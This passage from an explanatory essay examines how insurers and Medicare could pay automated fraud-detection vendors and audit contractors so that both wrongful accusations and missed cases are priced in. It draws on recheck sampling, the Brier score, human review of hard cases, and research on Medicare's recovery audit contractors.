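Missed cases are harder to count because they are rarer. If four of the 400 cleared drivers had tampered, the best estimate would be 900 missed cases, but the true number could be from about 250 to 2,300. The detector described earlier missed only five tamperers among the 9,707 drivers it didn't flag. A sample of 400 of those drivers would probably include none of the five, and that result would be consistent with as many as 72 missed tamperers.

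The body can learn more from the same number of rechecks by selecting more of the cleared drivers with the highest scores and weighting the results, so that a driver who had a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten drivers. It should still recheck some low-scoring drivers, whose cases may contain fraud the software doesn't recognise. Revelas and colleagues describe the choice of claims to investigate as a trade-off between using what an insurer already knows about fraud and learning about new types.

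### Charging for both errors

Suppose the insurers pay the vendor a flat $30 per case, or $3 million a year, and then charge it for the cost of its errors. A wrongful cancellation costs a driver $2,000, including a more expensive replacement policy, bus fares and distress. A missed tamperer costs the other policyholders $500. With an estimated 1,000 wrongful findings and 900 missed cases, the charges come to $2 million and $450,000, which leaves the vendor $550,000.

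Suppose the vendor could lower its threshold and find fault in 1,000 more cases, each with a 60 per cent chance of being tampering. A fee of $100 per finding would earn it another $100,000. Under the two charges, it would save $300,000 on the 600 tamperers it no longer missed, but pay $800,000 for 400 more wrongful findings. Because a wrongful finding costs it four times as much as a missed case, it does best by finding fault only when the probability of tampering is at least 0.80. Halving both charges would leave that threshold unchanged but halve the vendor's financial incentive to invest in a better detector.

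Sampling error alone could raise or lower the charge for wrongful findings by nearly $600,000, which is more than the vendor's profit. To reduce this risk, the insurers could average the results over several years or pay for more rechecks. At $200 each, the 800 rechecks cost $160,000, or $1.60 per case.

An insurer has little reason to offer such a contract, because Dana bears most of the $2,000 loss. A regulator would probably have to require it. The regulator would also have to decide where the charges go, since an insurer that kept them would pay less for its software whenever the software wrongly accused someone. The money could compensate drivers instead.

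### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The vendor could also report a probability for each case and leave the decision to someone else. The insurers then need to pay the vendor so that reporting honestly is most profitable. Statisticians call such a payment rule a proper scoring rule.

A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the recheck finds tampering and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the vendor thinks a driver is 60 per cent likely to have tampered. If it reports 0.60, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it exaggerates and reports 0.90, or understates and reports 0.30, its expected score is 0.33.

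In general, if the vendor believes the probability is p and reports q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The vendor can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the insurers used the plain difference instead of its square, a vendor that believed the probability was 0.60 would score 0.48 on average by reporting 0.60 and 0.40 by reporting 1, so it would do better by claiming to be certain.

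A fee per finding gives the vendor no reason to report honestly. If the insurer cancels every policy that scores above 0.80 and pays the vendor for each cancellation, the vendor earns the most by scoring every policy above 0.80.

The Brier score can mislead when fault is rare. If 1 per cent of drivers tamper, a vendor that reports 0.01 for every driver gets an average score of 0.0099, which looks excellent even though it has identified nobody. The insurers should therefore pay only for improvement on that baseline. The score also depends on who decides the outcome. If the insurer's own staff decide it, the vendor will earn most by predicting their decisions.

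### Passing a case on

Software can also abstain by passing the case to a person. Suppose a careful human decision costs $200 and is always right. If a wrong cancellation does $2,000 of harm and wrongly clearing a driver does $500, abstaining is the cheapest option when the probability of tampering is between 0.40 and 0.90. Below 0.40, clearing the driver does less than $200 of harm on average, and above 0.90, cancelling does less than $200.

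If 0.83 were an accurate probability, cancelling Dana's policy would do $340 of expected harm and clearing her would do $415, so passing the case to a human for $200 would be better than either. The range of probabilities where this is the best choice narrows as human decisions become more expensive, and disappears when they cost $400.

If the vendor earns nothing when it abstains, it will guess. If it collects its $30 and pays nothing towards the review, it will pass on every hard case. Charging it the $200 for the review gives it the right incentive. Dana's cover also has to continue until someone decides.

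### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare was paying firms for findings long before WISeR. Its recovery audit contractors check bills it has already paid and earn a percentage of the payment errors they correct. They investigate hospitals, doctors and other providers, not patients. After a pilot from 2005 to 2008, CMS extended the programme to the whole country, and in 2011 it let the contractors challenge hospital admissions as unnecessary.

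Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, describes how Medicare paid four firms, each covering one region, to review hospital bills. A firm's software flagged a bill, and a nurse or medical coder usually read the patient's records. If the reviewer decided that the patient had not needed admission, Medicare took its money back and the firm received between 9 and 12.5 per cent of it, or $450 to $625 on a $5,000 stay. The amount firms reclaimed from hospitals rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012.

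In 2011, 57 per cent of the firms' manual reviews ended without a finding of fault, and the firms earned nothing for those reviews. One reason may be that hospitals have lawyers and billing staff, so a weak finding against a hospital is less likely to be upheld than one against a driver or a patient.

As hospitals contested the findings, appeals to administrative law judges rose by 500 per cent between 2011 and 2013, and 800,000 were waiting by mid-2014, according to an appendix to Shi's study. CMS offered hospitals 68 per cent of each disputed claim if they dropped all their appeals, and they dropped almost 350,000 for $1.5 billion. Because of the settlement, nobody knows how many of those findings were right. The number of appeals isn't a reliable guide, since hospitals had coordinated a campaign to overwhelm the system. CMS paused most of the audits in 2014 and allowed a much more limited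 version from late 2015.

### What the audits achieved

Shi measured the effect of the audits by comparing neighbouring hospitals across the borders between the firms' regions, before and after the change. Some firms audited far more than others. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.4 per cent of its admissions audited in 2011, while hospitals within 100 miles of it in Kansas averaged 5.4 per cent. Since a hospital's own behaviour could attract auditors, the study used the audit rate at other hospitals in the same state to predict each hospital's rate.

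Auditing one more admission in every hundred led hospitals to cut their Medicare admissions by about 2 per cent by 2012. About 89 per cent of Medicare's savings came from these avoided admissions, and 11 per cent came from money that audit firms reclaimed. Every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29, depending on how much of the reclaimed money it returned in the settlement. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for each $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of that was a one-time cost in 2011, which probably included software for checking whether an admission was necessary.

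Shi then looked for harm to patients, using a 2013 rule that barred the firms from challenging any stay that crossed two midnights. The count began when the patient reached the emergency department, so someone who arrived just after midnight was less likely to qualify than someone who arrived just before. In Florida, hospitals became slightly less likely to admit patients who arrived just after midnight. For those of medium severity, the chance of admission fell by up to 25 per cent, but even they were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

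This is good evidence that the audits cut spending without obvious harm to patients. The study provides little evidence about the effect of the percentage fee, because it compares more auditing with less, and all four firms received a percentage rather than flat pay. It also doesn't measure how many findings were wrong.

The patients may have lost less than Dana would if her insurer cancelled her policy. In Florida, hospitals kept more patients under observation, and the increase matched the fall in admissions. Observation is classed as outpatient care, and patients often can't tell it from a short admission, but Medicare pays two to three times as much for the admission. Part of the saving therefore came from paying less for similar care. A patient whose request WISeR refuses, however, may get no treatment.

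### The fee today

The programme now has five regions and two contractors, Performant and Cotiviti, according to CMS's *Medicare Fee for Service Recovery Audit Program*. Cotiviti won the three newest contracts in April 2025. In June 2026, MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, still listed the recovery auditors among the contractors that recover improper payments.

Under CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025) for the new contracts, a firm can't collect its fee until the provider has lost at the second level of appeal or failed to appeal in time. It must repay the fee if the provider wins at any level. But apart from its costs, repayment leaves the firm no worse off than if it had cleared the bill, so without other safeguards it would have reason to make even doubtful findings.

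An accuracy bonus gives the firm a stronger reason to avoid wrong findings. An outside contractor audits the firm's decisions every month, and each percentage point of accuracy above 95 adds 0.2 points to the fee. A firm with a 15 per cent fee, accuracy above 95 per cent, and 100 findings worth $10,000 each would earn $1,500 from one more finding. If that finding is wrong, accuracy falls by about one point, which costs the firm about $2,000 in fees on the other findings. A doubtful finding is profitable if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being right, or more than 57 per cent if providers successfully appeal every wrong one.

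If the firm's accuracy is below 95 per cent, it has no bonus to lose, though CMS can reduce its work or end its contract. A perfect accuracy score adds one point to the fee, while reviewing bills less than six months old adds 1.5 points.

These audits aren't blind, because the firm sends the auditors its whole case file, including the letter announcing the result. The firm must also recheck its own reviewers' work each month, but only on cases where they found an improper payment, so these checks won't reveal bills they wrongly cleared. According to CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025), the law requires CMS to report to Congress each year on how well the firms identify and recoup improper payments and how much they save Medicare. The requirement doesn't mention wrongful findings.

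### Whose costs the models count

Some recent research models include the cost of errors, but only the cost to the organisation. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025) looks for romance frauds committed by the same suspect, using the cases of 61 victims that the police had already linked to suspects. It sets the cost of a missed link at £1,690, the median amount stolen, and of a false link at £1,040, the Home Office's estimate of what an investigation costs.

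With those prices, police should, under the threshold formula, act on any link that is more than 38 per cent likely to be real. The calculation leaves out the harm to a person whom police wrongly connect to a crime. If that harm were valued at £5,000, the threshold would be 78 per cent.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes a widely applicable approach of estimating probabilities first and then choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. But its cost formula assumes that an intervention affects only the cases where the predicted event would have happened, so the only cost it includes for an unnecessary intervention is what the operator spends on it. This may be reasonable for a reminder letter, but not for cancelling an honest driver's policy.

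Including the harm to the person requires only one more number, but choosing it is difficult because an operator that has to pay for the harm will prefer a low figure. Ombudsman awards and court damages could provide a starting point.

### When the reviewers are wrong too

Reviewers may share the system's bias. If 30 per cent of findings are wrong, but reviewers repeat the mistake in two-thirds of those cases, the recheck will show an error rate of only 10 per cent. The independent body can test for this by adding cases with known answers. For example, engineers could unplug the device in some test cars and drain the battery in others, then mix the files from these tests with the real ones.

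Reviewers' random mistakes also matter, especially when the error being measured is rare. Suppose reviewers get 5 per cent of all cases wrong. If 10 per cent of findings of fault are wrong, reviewers will report about 14 per cent, because they will also overturn some correct findings. If 1 per cent of cleared drivers tampered, reviewers will report almost 6 per cent. The test cases can show how often reviewers err, which allows a correction, but for missed tampering the correction would be several times larger than the true rate.

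Sometimes nobody can establish what happened, such as whether Mr S had a jammer. Reviewers should be able to say that they can't tell, instead of guessing. If they judge 10 per cent of findings wrong and can't decide another 15 per cent, the error rate is between 10 and 25 per cent. Charging the vendor for undecided findings would give it a reason to keep evidence such as Dana's voltage log.

Medicare already estimates its payment errors from a random sample of claims, in a programme separate from the recovery audits. The improper payment rate for traditional Medicare was 6.55 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*. That figure includes payments that couldn't be judged for lack of information, and CMS warns that it doesn't measure fraud. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, audited the sampling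 method in 2026. So random rechecking is feasible on a large scale, at least for a public payer.

### Gaming the sample

A vendor that knows which cases reviewers will see can take more care with those. The independent body should therefore draw the sample after the vendor has decided the cases, from a list the vendor can't edit. In the Gujarat trial, pollution auditors likewise didn't know in advance which of their readings engineers would repeat.

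The list also has to include cases that ended without a formal finding, such as Mr S's, which Haven recorded as his own request to cancel. If the list leaves them out, a vendor can improve its error rate by pressing people to withdraw.

### What honest customers would pay

A system that finds fault less often lets more cheats through, and insurers pass the cost on to their other customers. In the example, leaving the 1,000 doubtful cases alone saves 400 honest drivers from losing $2,000 each, but it also lets 600 tamperers keep their policies, which costs $300,000. Shared among a million policyholders, that is 30 cents each. Passing all 1,000 cases to a human decider would cost $200,000 and, if the decider were always right, would catch the tamperers while still protecting the honest drivers.

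Weaker enforcement could raise the cost further by encouraging more people to cheat. Most of the savings in Shi's study came from hospitals admitting fewer patients, not from bills that auditors caught. But wrongful findings also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an insurer cancels the policies of 95 per cent of tamperers and 2 per cent of honest drivers, unplugging the device raises a driver's risk of cancellation by 93 percentage points. If the insurer lowers its threshold and cancels the policies of 98 per cent of tamperers and 20 per cent of honest drivers, the difference falls to 78 points.

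In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model a related choice, in which people can fake information about themselves and an organisation decides how often to check it and how much a person loses if caught. People in the model respond only to the product of the two, so a 5 per cent chance of losing $20,000 deters them as much as a 50 per cent chance of losing $2,000. An organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks.

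Michigan's penalty of four times the overpayment, combined with automatic findings of fraud, resembles the first choice. But more checking isn't always better, because it also leads to accusations against some honest people. In the model, the best amount of checking is just enough to make cheating not worth the risk. This assumes that people know how often the organisation checks, since a driver who has never heard of an inspection can't take the risk into account.
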